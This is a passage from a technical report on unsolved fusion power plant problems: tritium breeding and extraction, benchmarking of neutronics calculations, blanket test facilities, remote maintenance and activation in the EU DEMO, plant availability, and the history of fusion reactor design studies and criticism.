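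When a column extracts 10% of the tritium per pass, the other 90% returns to the blanket with the liquid, which then collects more. The concentration rises until the column removes as much tritium on each pass as the blanket adds. At that point, the liquid entering the column contains ten times the tritium it gained on its last trip through the blanket, and a tritium atom takes ten passes on average to be extracted.

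The cost is more leakage. Suppose that 0.1% of the tritium in the liquid escapes through hot pipes on each trip. The share of all bred tritium that the plant loses is then

leak per pass / (leak per pass + extraction per pass) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 10) ≈ 1%

A 525-megawatt plant with a TBR of 1.1 breeds about 88 grams of tritium a day at full power, so it would lose almost 0.9 grams a day. If the column extracted 50% per pass, the loss would fall to less than 0.2 grams a day. However, if each three-metre column removed 10% of the tritium that reached it, extracting 90% in one pass would take about 22 columns in a row.

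### Checking the neutron calculations

Every TBR for a power plant comes from a computer calculation. From 1984 to 1993, Japanese and American researchers compared such calculations with experiments at the Fusion Neutronics Source (FNS), a D-T neutron generator in Japan. They placed blocks of blanket material near the generator and measured the tritium, neutron energies and heating inside. For some tests they moved a hollow block two metres long back and forth past the source, to imitate neutrons arriving from an extended plasma. *Summary of experiments and analysis from the JAERI/USDOE collaborative program* describes how the researchers turned the errors into safety factors, which designers can use to decide how much extra breeding to plan for.

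Later tests at FNS used layered models of ceramic blankets. *Progress in the blanket neutronics experiments at JAERI/FNS* (Sato, Verzilov and colleagues, 2006) reports that calculations overestimated total tritium production by 1 to 4%. The overestimate was 11 to 13% when the team added a reflector, which sends stray neutrons back towards the blanket.

An error of that size would use up most of a plant's margin. If the TBR of about 1.15 from tokamak power-plant studies were 11 to 13% too high, the true value would be only 1.02 to 1.04. Neutrons in a tokamak also bounce between walls, so the test with a reflector may be more realistic.

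The measurements also had errors. Hori and Enoeda (2003) give an accuracy of 10% for tritium measurements in a similar model blanket at FNS. In *Investigation on the TPR prediction accuracy in blanket neutronics experiments with reflector*, Kondo, Yagi and colleagues re-examined a 2003 experiment in which the calculation was about 10% too high, but only when a steel reflector was attached. An error in counting tritium should affect tests with and without a reflector about equally, so this suggests a problem in how the calculations treat reflected neutrons. In a European test of a ceramic and beryllium blanket, however, the calculation slightly underestimated the tritium.

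### The BABY and LIBRA experiments

MIT is testing molten salts in steps, starting with an experiment called BABY. The first version held 100 millilitres of salt. *Advancing Tritium Self-Sufficiency in Fusion Power Plants* (2024) explains that the team began with a mixture of lithium fluoride and lithium chloride, which contains no toxic beryllium, so they could get the equipment working first.

*BABY 1L* (Delaporte-Mathurin, Goles and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which held one litre of the same mixture in a metal crucible at 630 °C or more. A small generator under the crucible fired 14 MeV neutrons into the salt. One stream of gas collected tritium from the top of the salt, and another collected tritium that had leaked through the crucible wall. Both streams bubbled through water, which captured the tritium for counting. Metal foils near the generator became radioactive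 in proportion to the number of neutrons, which provided the neutron count needed to calculate the ratio.

| Salt volume | Measured TBR | Calculated TBR | Measured compared with calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 litres | 0.00036 | 0.00047 | 23% lower |
| 1 litre, average of four runs | 0.00246 | 0.00208 | 18% higher |

These values are tiny because most of the neutrons missed the salt or passed through it. The experiments test the team's methods, but not whether a full blanket could reach a TBR of 1. Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues describe the agreement at one litre as very good, but an 18% difference is too large for a plant with a margin of 10 or 15%. Most of the uncertainty came from counting the neutrons.

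One of the four runs gave a TBR of 0.00403, almost twice the calculated value. The team thinks some of this tritium had stuck to surfaces in earlier runs and came off when they added hydrogen to the gas. If so, the extra tritium was produced in those earlier runs, and the average of all four is a better estimate than any single run.

Adding hydrogen to the gas also sped up tritium collection, which took 30 to 60 days with pure helium but four days when the gas contained 0.1% hydrogen from the start. More than 96% of the tritium came out as HT or T₂ with or without added hydrogen, so a change in the tritium's chemical form cannot fully explain the speed-up. The team suspects that hydrogen was displacing tritium from metal surfaces. They detected leaked tritium in the outer gas stream only after they had added hydrogen. Bubbling pure helium through the salt for 19 days had no clear effect,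 perhaps because the bubbles barely stirred it.

If tritium took 30 days to leave the salt in the 525-megawatt plant, about 2.6 kg would build up in the salt, more than many estimates of the whole start-up inventory. A plant would pump its salt through an extractor instead of leaving it in a pot, so the tritium should leave much faster, but nobody has measured how much faster at that scale.

MIT has since also irradiated FLiBe, and plans two larger experiments called LIBRA. *LIBRA* (Woller, 2025) describes the first as a double-walled tank holding about 100 litres of the beryllium-free salt, with an alumina coating to reduce leaks. The second would hold 700 litres of FLiBe, with the neutron generator inside the salt so that few neutrons escape. Its goal is a TBR of at least 1. The generator's maximum output is 6.5 billion neutrons a second, so even at a TBR of 1 the experiment would breed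 only about three billionths of a gram of tritium a day.

### Larger test facilities

Under Britain's Lithium Breeding Tritium Innovation programme (LIBRTI), UKAEA is developing a facility at Culham in Oxfordshire that could expose up to 6 cubic metres of breeder to D-T neutrons, thousands of times more than BABY. It plans to test ceramics, liquid metals and molten salts. The American company SHINE Technologies will supply the neutron source. The programme has a budget of £220 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined in July 2026 and will build the first test units. It hopes to show net tritium production, meaning more than one tritium atom per neutron.

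LIBRTI's neutrons will have the right energy, but Fusion Energy Base's *CFS joins the UKAEA's LIBRTI tritium breeding program* puts their flux at a thousand to ten thousand times below that of the ARC plant. SHINE's existing source produces up to 4.6 × 10¹³ neutrons a second, enough to breed about 20 micrograms of tritium a day at a TBR of 1. That is plenty for checking calculations, but it will not heat or damage a blanket as a plant would.

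The Japanese company Kyoto Fusioneering runs UNITY-1, which pumps lead-lithium through a 4-tesla magnetic field without tritium or neutrons. Its joint venture with Canadian Nuclear Laboratories is building UNITY-2 at Chalk River, Ontario, which will carry tritium through the fuel cycle, from plasma exhaust through purification and back to the fuel supply. UNITY-2 will also have a liquid-metal loop for testing tritium extraction. Nuclear News' *Construction begins on UNITY-2 fusion fuel cycle test facility* (2025) reported the start of construction in November 2025, and in February 2026 Kyoto Fusioneering still expected commissioning late that year.

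In June 2026, General Atomics (2026) announced that it was designing a facility in San Diego with the U.S. Department of Energy to test full-scale blankets. Engineers would check whether the circulating fluids could remove heat, withstand mechanical stress and release fuel at power-plant levels. A conference summary, *Advancing Fusion Energy* (2026), adds that the facility would have a strong magnetic field. Tests with neutrons and tritium would come later. General Atomics has not committed to building the facility, although California has awarded the company a $20 million tax credit for it. Nuclear News' *DOE funds ORNL and Kyoto Fusioneering test facility* (2026) reports that the Energy Department also agreed in August to fund UNITY-3, a blanket test facility at Oak Ridge.

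ITER will test small sections of blanket, called test blanket modules, in openings in its vessel. The modules will be exposed to a burning plasma, D-T neutrons and a strong magnetic field together, so engineers can compare heating, tritium production and extraction with their predictions. But the modules will cover only a small part of the wall, so the tests can't show that a whole plant would breed enough tritium. The modules also won't receive enough neutrons to show how a blanket ages.

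| Facility | Conditions it would combine | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| LIBRTI | D-T neutrons, large volumes of breeder, tritium recovery | a power plant's neutron flux |
| UNITY-1 | flowing metal, magnetic field, high temperature | neutrons and tritium |
| UNITY-2 | tritium, flowing metal, fuel processing | fusion neutrons |
| General Atomics | full-size parts, heat, stress, magnetic field | neutrons and tritium, at least at first |
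| ITER modules | plasma, neutrons, magnetic field, tritium | a complete blanket and a high dose |

No existing facility exposes a full-size blanket to a plant's heat, magnetic field, mechanical stress and neutrons at once. Separate tests may miss how these conditions affect each other. In Tokamak Energy's simulations of liquid lithium, for example, uneven heating caused slow currents that the magnetic field reshaped. The currents changed how heat moved through the blanket, and the company expects them to affect where tritium collects.

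Commonwealth Fusion Systems may have to find out about such effects in its own power plant, ARC, which it expects to generate electricity in the early 2030s. LIBRTI's molten-salt test is not due until 2030, and ITER's first D-T plasma is not due until 2039.

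## How can a plant be repaired when no one can go near it?

The first wall, blankets and divertor of a fusion plant wear out after a few years, and a leaking blanket has to be replaced sooner. These parts are radioactive, so remotely controlled machines have to do the work, and the plant earns nothing until they finish.

### What becomes radioactive

Activation happens when a neutron turns a stable nucleus into an unstable one. In steel, much of the early radioactivity comes from the iron itself. Neutrons turn some of it into manganese-54, which has a half-life of about ten months and emits penetrating gamma rays. Steelmakers can't avoid this, so any steel wall will be dangerous for years after shutdown.

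Other elements in the alloy matter more later on. Cobalt becomes cobalt-60, a strong gamma emitter with a half-life of just over five years. Nickel, molybdenum and niobium produce isotopes that last much longer, such as niobium-94, which has a half-life of about 20,000 years. In *Tritium Breeding Blankets for Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, Gehrig and Humrickhouse advise designers to avoid all four elements.

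The aim is to keep the waste below the limit for Class C, the most radioactive low-level waste that American operators can normally bury near the surface. To meet the limit, a steelmaker has to keep each troublesome element below a maximum concentration. Gehrig and Humrickhouse reproduce these maximums on a scale from "unlimited" to 0.00001%, or one part in ten million. They assume four years at 5 megawatts per square metre, which is about 200 dpa. A wall replaced at 20 dpa could contain more of the unwanted elements, but replacing it sooner would produce more waste.

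316 stainless steel contains more than 10% nickel and 2 to 3% molybdenum, so it is a poor choice near the plasma. Reduced-activation steels such as EUROFER use tungsten, vanadium and tantalum instead of molybdenum and niobium. They can meet the US Class C limit for low-level waste, but only if steelmakers keep impurities very low. Other countries define low-level waste differently, so a steel that meets the US limit may fail elsewhere.

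Radioactive atoms also give off heat. In the cases Gehrig and Humrickhouse show, a machine still produces 7 to 12 megawatts one second after shutdown, mostly in tungsten parts. The figure can reach 18 megawatts with other breeding materials. Most of the heat in FLiBe comes from nitrogen-16, which soon disappears because its half-life is seven seconds.

*EU DEMO Remote Maintenance System development during the Pre-Concept Design Phase* (Crofts, Loving and colleagues) estimates the conditions inside the European DEMO about a month after shutdown. The dose rate near the centre of the machine could approach 2,000 sieverts an hour, four times the maximum expected in ITER. At that rate, a person would receive 5 sieverts, which is often fatal, in nine seconds. In the access ports, which the blankets shield, the rate is about 1 sievert an hour, so a worker would reach a typical annual limit of 20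 millisieverts in just over a minute. Blanket parts would also heat themselves to more than 200 °C once operators disconnected their cooling.

### Replacing a blanket in the European DEMO

The European DEMO has 80 blanket segments, each about 12 metres tall. Magnet coils surround the vessel, so machines can reach the segments only through long, narrow ports between the coils. There are 16 upper ports, with five segments below each. Crofts and colleagues assumed that a segment would weigh up to 80 tonnes. *Progress in the development of the in-vessel transporter* (Bachmann, Janeschitz and colleagues, 2023) allows for up to 180 tonnes, in case heavy lead-lithium remains inside.

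Operators would first wait about 30 days for the vessel to cool and the short-lived radioactivity to fade. They would switch off the magnets, let gas into the vessel and drain the coolant. They would then take the divertor out through the lower ports to make room to move the inner blanket segments.

The pipes come out next. Each segment has four, two for cooling and two for extracting tritium, which makes 320 in all (Mozzillo, Bachmann and colleagues, 2024, *Replacement strategy of the EU-DEMO and CFETR breeding blanket pipes*). A tool lowered inside each pipe cuts it near the blanket, and another cuts the far end from outside. A frame holds the pipes in each port together so a machine can lift them out as one bundle of about six tonnes.

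The segments leave through the same port. *Conceptual study of the remote maintenance of the DEMO breeding blanket* (Bachmann, Gliss and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept in which a sealed steel container about 20 metres high, called a cask, docks to the port. A double door between them keeps radioactive dust and tritium out of the building. A 33-tonne lifting machine comes down on rails inside the cask and grips a segment. It tilts the segment a few degrees to free it from its supports, moves it under the opening and pulls it up. The three outer segments come out first, then the two inner ones. Each goes to a separate building, where an oven at about 800 to 1,000 °C drives out tritium before operators store the segment as waste.

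The lift is difficult because the gaps between segments are only 20 millimetres wide, and the machine must place each new segment to within 5 millimetres. Crofts and colleagues estimate that neutrons could change the shape of a used segment by up to 100 millimetres. The machine must also grip most segments off-centre, so both the segment and the lifter bend and swing. Crofts and colleagues know of no other machine that moves such a heavy, flexible load from a single point along such a complicated path.

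The first design phase, from 2014 to 2020, ended without a solution. One design needed a 30-tonne tungsten counterweight that would not fit in the port. Another used a telescopic mast so flexible that the bottom of a segment would have moved about 350 millimetres. The best candidate could not withstand the earthquake that designers had to plan for. External reviewers concluded that nobody had found a viable way to maintain the blanket remotely.

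The concept by Bachmann and colleagues came after this review. By 2023 they had calculated that the main parts were strong enough, but only for an earthquake a third as severe as the one the earlier design could not withstand. They still had to work out how to control the movements, route the cables and rescue a lifter that got stuck with a segment halfway out, and they had no full-scale test facility.

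Operators bring new segments in by the same route, then weld the pipes back on. By then, neutrons have produced some helium in the steel of the old pipes. The heat of welding lets the helium gather into bubbles, which can crack the joint. Mozzillo and colleagues want to reuse the pipe bundles to reduce waste, but note that researchers still have to verify that the irradiated steel can be rewelded.

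Crofts and colleagues tested lasers for this job. The lasers cut pipe 5 millimetres thick in 34 seconds and welded pipe 3 millimetres thick in 25 seconds, although the welds did not fully meet the standards. Some pipes in Mozzillo and colleagues' design are much thicker, at 16 millimetres. Farquhar, Davies and colleagues, in *Parametric modelling of EU-DEMO remote maintenance strategies and concepts*, estimate that laser cutting would save about 400 hours but laser welding only about 27, because every joint needs heat treatment after welding.

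Operators then check the joints for leaks. The rest of the machine is too large to inspect by hand, so Crofts and colleagues tried automating the work with two industrial robots. The robots replaced a wall tile in 18 out of 20 attempts. When they had to find the damaged tiles first, they completed the job in only 3 out of 5 attempts.

Farquhar and colleagues work to a limit of 250 days for the whole outage, with 30 days for cooling, 190 for the work and 30 for pumping out and conditioning the vessel. They estimate that replacing all the blankets would take 155 to 825 days, depending on how many ports the machines worked in at once. Crofts, Loving and colleagues, in *Early definition of the Maintenance Management Plan is essential*, give 206 days for four sets of machines using casks. A large shielded room (a hot cell) above the tokamak would reduce this to 182 days because the machines could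 move segments without casks.

These estimates depend heavily on experience from an experiment, the Joint European Torus (JET). *Pre-conceptual Design Assessment of DEMO Remote Maintenance* (2013) extrapolated from work on JET, assumed 16-hour working days and allowed about 20% for failures of the remote equipment. On that basis, *Maintenance Duration Estimate for a DEMO Fusion Power Plant* (2014) estimated that maintenance would take 22 months with one set of machines and about six months with four.

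### What JET showed

JET was a large tokamak at Culham in England. After its D-T experiments in 1997, the dose rate inside was about 4.5 millisieverts an hour, enough to give a worker JET's full annual allowance in one hour. Operators therefore replaced the whole divertor from another room, using MASCOT, a two-armed manipulator on the end of a ten-metre jointed boom. The job involved about 600 components and took about 20 weeks.

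JET later received a new inner wall of beryllium and tungsten. Engineers estimated that job at about 7,000 components in a year, more than four times as many per week as in 1998. By then they had over 15 years and 20,000 hours of experience inside the vessel, according to *Factors Affecting Remote Handling Productivity during Installation of the ITERLike Wall*. They had also learned to handle many parts not designed for remote handling.

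JET showed that remote handling can rebuild the inside of a tokamak, but conditions there were much easier than they would be in the European DEMO. DEMO's dose rate would be more than 400,000 times as high as JET's in 1998, high enough to ruin ordinary cameras quickly. The winch on JET's MASCOT manipulator can lift 100 kilograms, and a DEMO blanket segment could weigh 1,800 times as much.

JET shut down in December 2023, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority expects dismantling and reuse of the site to take until about 2040. Operators planned to collect 60 samples for analysis before removing more than 4,000 tiles and other components, according to World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET*. They have overhauled the MASCOT robot, which lets them feel the forces on its arms.

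The removed parts absorbed tritium during the D-T experiments. World Nuclear News' *Detritiation facility reopens at Culham* (2026) reports that they count as intermediate-level waste when they leave the machine. Heating them in a furnace can remove enough tritium to reclassify them as low-level waste, which is up to ten times cheaper to dispose of. In trials, the furnace treated whole components and mixtures of materials, so operators may not need to take everything apart first. They are still measuring how much tritium remains after treatment. A power plant will have the same problem on a larger scale, and even a well-chosen steel can become expensive waste if it holds too much tritium.

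### How much of the time could a plant run?

Whyte and colleagues extend their wear formula, in which a wall runs for X / P years, to include the time it takes to replace the wall. X is the wall's energy limit and P the fusion power, both per square metre. If replacement takes τ years, the share of time the plant can run, which they call the utilisation U, is

U = (X / P) / (X / P + τ) = 1 / (1 + τP / X)

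They find X by dividing the damage limit by 0.8 × 10, as in their 25 dpa example. A limit of 20 dpa gives X = 2.5 megawatt-years per square metre, and 100 dpa gives 12.5. If replacement takes six months, τ is 0.5 years. For a 20 dpa wall at 4 megawatts per square metre, U is then 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 4 / 2.5), or 56%.

| Damage limit | Fusion power per m² | Running time | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dpa | 2 MW | 15 months | 71% |
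| 20 dpa | 4 MW | 7.5 months | 56% |
| 100 dpa | 2 MW | 75 months | 93% |
| 100 dpa | 4 MW | 37.5 months | 86% |

The conversion from dpa is accurate only to about a factor of two, so the 56% could be anything from 38 to 71%.

Cost studies usually assume that plants will do better than this. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 sources and used capacity factors of 75 to 80% for magnetic fusion plants. A capacity factor is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. At 4 megawatts per square metre, and with six months for each replacement, a wall would have to last 48 to 64 dpa for a plant to reach those capacity factors, even if nothing else ever stopped the plant. The European DEMO's first blanket has a limit of 20 dpa.

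With a 20 dpa wall, doubling the power from 2 to 4 megawatts per square metre raises the average output by only 56%, because the plant stops more often. However high the power, the average cannot exceed X / τ, or 5 megawatts per square metre.

A shorter replacement time can raise U as much as a tougher material. A 20 dpa wall that takes five weeks to replace gives the same utilisation as a 100 dpa wall that takes six months. Whyte and colleagues conclude that a wall that is quick and cheap to replace is better economically than one that lasts as long as possible. But the plant would need five times as many walls and would have to dispose of them all.

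All the authors are affiliated with Rutherford Energy Ventures, a consulting and investment advisory firm that specialises in fusion. This interest matters more for the costs and lifetimes they treat as typical than for the formula, because anyone can check the algebra.

U is only an upper limit, because X is itself optimistic and the formula leaves out breakdowns and routine maintenance.

Routine maintenance could greatly reduce how much the European DEMO runs. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the plant would replace its blankets after the equivalent of 1.58 years at full power. With a 250-day outage, the formula gives a utilisation of 70%. But the 1.58 years of running would be spread over 3.7 calendar years, so the plant would run about 36% of the time, counting the outage. Much of the difference comes from planned work outside the vessel. Four-day stops every couple of weeks would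 take up 18 to 20% of the plant's life, and longer yearly stops another 8 to 10%. A plant that runs so little would also struggle to breed enough tritium.

### When parts fail early

Some parts will fail before they wear out. Engineers describe this with two averages, the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR). If failures were the only reason to stop, then

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

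The plant has to stop if any one of the 80 blanket segments fails. If each segment has a 99% chance of lasting until its planned replacement, the chance that all 80 will last is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Raising each segment's chance to 99.9% raises the chance for all 80 to 92%.

Each failure would also shut the plant down for a long time. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that replacing the blankets in a single sector would take 39 to 45 days. If the plant also needs 30 days to cool and 30 days to pump down, as in a planned outage, the total is about 105 days. To keep availability at 90%, the plant would have to run nine times as long between blanket failures, or about 2.6 years. Each of the 80 segments would then need a mean time between failures (MTBF) 80 times as long, about 207 years. This means that only about one in 207 segments could fail each year, not that any segment has to last 207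 years. The 320 pipes would each need an MTBF of more than 800 years, even if no other parts failed.

Nobody knows whether designers can achieve this, because no breeding blanket has ever run in a tokamak. Farquhar and colleagues modelled failures of the maintenance machines but had too little information to include failures of the plant itself.

Failures can be added to Whyte and colleagues' formula:

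U = 1 / (1 + τP / X + MTTR / MTBF)

If each segment failed once in 20 years on average, the plant would have a blanket failure about every three months of running, and each failure would stop the plant for 105 days. For the 100 dpa wall at 4 megawatts per square metre, U would fall from 86% to 43%. A wall that never wore out would raise U only to 46%. In such a plant, a better steel would help much less than a more reliable weld or a faster repair.

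### Faster repairs and fewer parts

Some designers want magnets that can be taken apart. MIT's original ARC concept has demountable coils, with joints that let operators open them and lift out the whole vacuum vessel in one piece. Its blanket is molten salt, so there are no heavy segments to manoeuvre through ports. But the joints have electrical resistance and produce heat inside very cold magnets. Whyte and colleagues also point out that the replacement time must include warming and cooling the magnets, emptying and refilling the blanket, and taking the vessel apart and reassembling it.

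Another option is a liquid wall, which neutrons cannot wear out. A thick layer of flowing salt or metal in front of the solid parts could make X very large and bring U close to 100%. Whyte and colleagues mention General Fusion's design, in which pistons push liquid lead-lithium inward to compress the plasma, and laser-driven designs with flowing salt. Other parts would then wear out first. A laser plant might need new optics, and General Fusion's pistons would have to withstand stresses above a gigapascal about once a second. In a tokamak, the magnetic field would slow a flowing metal wall.

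The European team is considering smaller changes, such as lighter segments, larger ports, lifting from above and below at once, or replacing only the armour that faces the plasma. Mechanical pipe connectors would be much faster than welding, but clamping several pipes together would take several meganewtons of force. Nobody has qualified a seal that meets DEMO's very low leak limit for helium at 96 times atmospheric pressure and 550 °C.

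Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the present DEMO design could meet its target of 30% availability over 20 years. That may be enough for a demonstration plant, but it is less than half the availability assumed for commercial plants in the cost studies. Larger ports would require changes to the magnets and the vessel, and Crofts and colleagues warn that these changes will cost many times more once detailed engineering has begun.

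## Did fusion researchers overlook these problems or postpone them?

Fusion researchers had described the fuel problem in some detail by 1957, and the wall and repair problems by 1973, but most of the delay in working on them came afterward. An early start on all three would have been valuable because late changes to a plant's design are so expensive.

### Blanket designs before 1965

The United States began secret research on fusion power in 1951. Lyman Spitzer of Princeton, one of its leaders, invented the stellarator, a closed magnetic device like the tokamak but with specially shaped coils that twist its field. Stix (1998) recounts in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* that Spitzer calculated the power of a D-T plasma in an early paper and wrote half a sentence about what the neutrons might do outside the machine. Stix thinks even that remark was about getting extra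 energy from a layer of fissile material.

By 1957 Spitzer and several colleagues had designed a blanket with liquid lithium in one set of steel tubes and water in another. *Blankets for Thermonuclear Reactors* (Barton and Strehlow, 1962) summarises the design, which was 48 centimetres thick and 44% steel by volume. Spitzer's team saw that pumping lithium across a strong magnetic field would take a great deal of power. An insulating coating inside the tubes would help, but they knew of none that would stay on steel without cracking or corroding, and designers of lead-lithium blankets are still looking for one.

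In *Appraisal of Possible Stellarator Blanket Systems*, Johnson (1957) compared this design with several alternatives, mainly by how easily a plant could recover tritium from each. Johnson favoured molten lithium nitrite, with water in separate tubes, and estimated that equipment costing less than $1.2 million could recover more than 99.9% of the tritium. Barton and Strehlow, at Oak Ridge, replied that nobody had demonstrated such processing and that radiation would probably break down the salt. They preferred FLiBe, the salt that Commonwealth Fusion Systems now plans to use in ARC.

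Both reports list requirements for a blanket. Johnson gives eight, including tritium recovery, low corrosion and safety. Barton and Strehlow give eleven, including low induced radioactivity. Neither list covers how long the steel would last or how to replace it. So in 1962 specialists were already familiar with the fuel problem but had given much less attention to the wall problem.

Barton and Strehlow also explained why so little work had been done. They wrote that the concentration on confinement had "resulted in little consideration of questions relating to energy extraction", and that strong sources of 14 MeV neutrons were not readily available for testing how blanket materials respond to radiation.

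### Confinement comes first

Government policy in the 1960s put confinement ahead of everything else. *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post, 2011) reprints the plan that the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sent to Congress in June 1966. The Commission thought it was too early to draw up a blueprint for a reactor. It covered tritium breeding in a few lines, saying studies had shown that it should be technically and economically feasible.

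The Commission was even willing to postpone other work on plasmas. Princeton's largest stellarator was losing particles much faster than expected, and the Commission suggested that the laboratory might pause its development of new heating methods to concentrate on the losses. Bishop's *Recent developments in Controlled Fusion*, an article from the same decade, likewise called adequate and stable confinement fusion's most critical problem.

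Researchers had a good reason to work in this order. The toroidal pinch, which confines plasma with the magnetic field of a current flowing through the plasma, once took up a large fraction of the world's fusion effort. Researchers dropped it after experiments showed that it was hopelessly unstable. If engineers had spent those years designing a blanket for the pinch, they would have wasted much of their time.

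### The Wisconsin design of 1973

*Fusion Research with a Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how an international team verified Soviet tokamak results and laboratories around the world dropped most of their other fusion concepts. Engineers now had a particular machine to design around. In 1972 W. F. Vogelsang of the University of Wisconsin published a paper on the breeding ratio, tritium inventory and doubling time of a D-T reactor, quantities that fuel-cycle models still calculate.

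Vogelsang then joined a much larger study, *UWMAK-I*, in which Badger, Abdou and colleagues (1973) designed a complete tokamak power plant with a thermal output of 5,000 megawatts. They used existing technology wherever possible, including ordinary 316 stainless steel, to find out which problems would remain. The Atomic Energy Commission's fusion division and a research foundation set up by Wisconsin's electric utilities helped pay for the work.

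The study treats wall damage in detail. Badger and colleagues calculated that, at a neutron load of 1.25 megawatts per square metre, the first wall would take about 18 dpa and gain 298 appm of helium each year. That is about 16 appm per dpa, not far from the 12 that European designers assume for their steel. Within two years the steel would stretch evenly by less than 0.5% before failing, so the team planned to replace the wall every two years. Parts further back would last 10 to 20 years.

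They also had a plan for repairs. The machine would come apart into 12 modules, each with its own magnet, and a motorised vehicle would carry each module to a shielded room. Each complete replacement would produce about 500 tonnes of radioactive steel. The work would reduce the plant's running time by about 6%, or about 44 days over two years. The shortest estimate for the European DEMO, which has a different layout, is more than three times as long.

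The Wisconsin team was most optimistic about fuel. They calculated a tritium breeding ratio of 1.49 and thought it was probably high enough to cover all uncertainties in the nuclear data or the design. Within two or three months, the plant would produce enough surplus tritium to start another. They considered breeding less tritium to get more energy from the neutrons. However, they expected the ratio to fall once the design included openings for fuelling, heating and pumping.

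Badger and colleagues designed UWMAK-I to draw attention to the technology that needed work, and they did not expect anyone to build it. They hoped that engineers would begin designing the first real fusion power plant in the 1980s.

### "The Trouble with Fusion"

In October 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, published an article in *Technology Review* called "The Trouble with Fusion". He accepted that D-T fusion might well succeed as science. His objection was to the power plant that would follow. Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, quotes the main steps of the argument:

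1. Neutrons from D-T fusion damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive.
2. A D-T reactor must be large. The plasma needs a radius of at least two to three metres, and limits on heat transfer would keep the first wall at about three metres even if physicists found a way to shrink the plasma. With the blanket, shield and magnets, the total radius comes to about five metres.
3. At equal rates of heat transfer, the inner wall receives ten times the neutron flux that the fuel in a fission reactor does.
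4. The machine combines some of the highest temperatures on Earth with some of the lowest, which makes it complex and therefore unreliable.
5. A power company that can already buy fission reactors has no reason to choose something larger, more expensive and less reliable.

Lidsky concluded, "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." He wanted researchers to work on fuels that release few or no neutrons.

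Stacey, a fusion engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had long been more hopeful. In 1980, during an international review of the engineering needs of fusion, he told The Christian Science Monitor's *Fusion* that there was "an awful lot" of work to do "but it is doable". His reply to Lidsky is strongest on size. He argued that better tokamak physics allowed a plasma radius of a metre or less, and that stronger wall materials would also relax the heat limit, giving a total radius of three to four metres. A recent design for a 1,000-megawatt power plant had a first-wall radius of 1.4 metres.

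A smaller machine makes the wall problem worse, though. The area of a doughnut-shaped wall is

area = 4π² × (large radius) × (small radius)

The large radius runs from the centre of the doughnut to the middle of the tube, and the small radius is the radius of the tube. Stacey gives the newer design a large radius of 5.6 metres, so its wall would cover about 310 square metres if the tube were round. UWMAK-I had 2,830 square metres of wall for about 1,500 megawatts of electricity. The newer plant would therefore produce about six times as much electricity per square metre of wall. A taller plasma or more efficient turbines would reduce that difference, but the wall would still wear out several times faster unless it were made of something better than ordinary stainless steel.

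Stacey was counting on better materials. He acknowledged that a D-T reactor makes about three times as many fast neutrons as a fission reactor of the same power, each with about ten times the energy, and that a stainless steel wall would need replacing about once a year. But he expected new ferritic steels and vanadium alloys to last much longer. The steels have improved since then, but the European DEMO would still need its blanket replaced regularly, and vanadium alloys are even further from being ready for use.

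On complexity, Stacey pointed to jet airliners, which are complicated and work well, and to the design of ITER, which had taken about 1,500 person-years and passed five separate reviews. But airliners became reliable because engineers could build many of them, inspect the parts that failed and try again. ITER's reviewers were judging an experiment, which does not have to breed its own fuel or survive a power plant's neutron dose.

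Lidsky's own remedy is no better. Stacey calculated that any other fuel would produce 50 to 100 times less power in a given volume at the same plasma pressure. Without neutrons to carry energy deep into the structure, nearly all the energy would also reach the wall as surface heat. Lidsky's claim that "no one will want it" is a forecast about prices. In 1999 Stacey estimated that fusion electricity would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission plants and twice as much as electricity from natural gas. These projections assumed that the plants would work as designed, so they cannot settle a dispute about reliability.

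### The shrinking fuel margin

Mohamed Abdou, one of the UWMAK-I designers, became much less confident about tritium. In *Overview of Analytical and Experimental Efforts on Tritium Breeding*, Abdou (1985) reported that the need for tritium self-sufficiency restricts how the plasma and many other parts of a plant can operate. Abdou, Vold and colleagues (1986) compared the TBR that plants would need with the TBR that various designs could achieve, and found the margin too small to cover the uncertainties.

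They listed conditions that would lower the required TBR. The plasma would have to burn more than 5% of its tritium, the tritium processing system would have to be more than 99% reliable, and operators would have to fix any failure in that system in less than a day. Tritium losses from exhaust processing, apart from decay, would have to stay below about 0.1%. The fuel-cycle studies of 2005 and 2021 list much the same conditions.

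Abdou and colleagues found that errors in the nuclear data and calculations mattered, but much less than uncertainty about what the plant would look like. More precise physics measurements therefore could not have restored the confidence of 1973. Restoring it required settling the design of the blanket, the openings in it and the processing plant, and then showing that they worked.

### Reviews and money

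Official reviewers repeatedly recommended research on materials and reactor design. The National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* advised the United States to study these as well as the main physical concepts when fusion researchers had nearly demonstrated scientific feasibility.

The clearest later assessment came from a panel of the U.S. government's fusion advisory committee, whose findings Zinkle (2012) presented in *Materials Science & Technology Research Opportunities Now and in the ITER Era*. The panel rated most of the technology for handling fusion's neutrons and fuel at about level 3 on a nine-level readiness scale, meaning that researchers were still exploring concepts. It called the lack of an intense fusion-like neutron source the largest obstacle to understanding neutron damage. It also found that "a lack of resources and test facilities" was hindering progress on blankets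 and power extraction, and that most American test stands were no longer unique or world-leading.

The panel also found that a fusion plant would have to control tritium losses about 100,000 times better than a fission reactor, per unit produced. ITER will handle tritium at the flow rates of a power plant, but it will not show how to remove tritium from a full breeding blanket and process it.

The panel wanted several medium-sized facilities, including one for blankets, and thought researchers could use them to answer many questions within five to ten years. Fourteen years later, General Atomics is still designing its blanket facility, and the Energy Department's roadmap still treats all three problems as open.

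The National Academies published a similar review of laser fusion, *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013). It found no insurmountable technological barrier, but warned that damage to the reaction chamber could affect whether a laser fusion plant is feasible.

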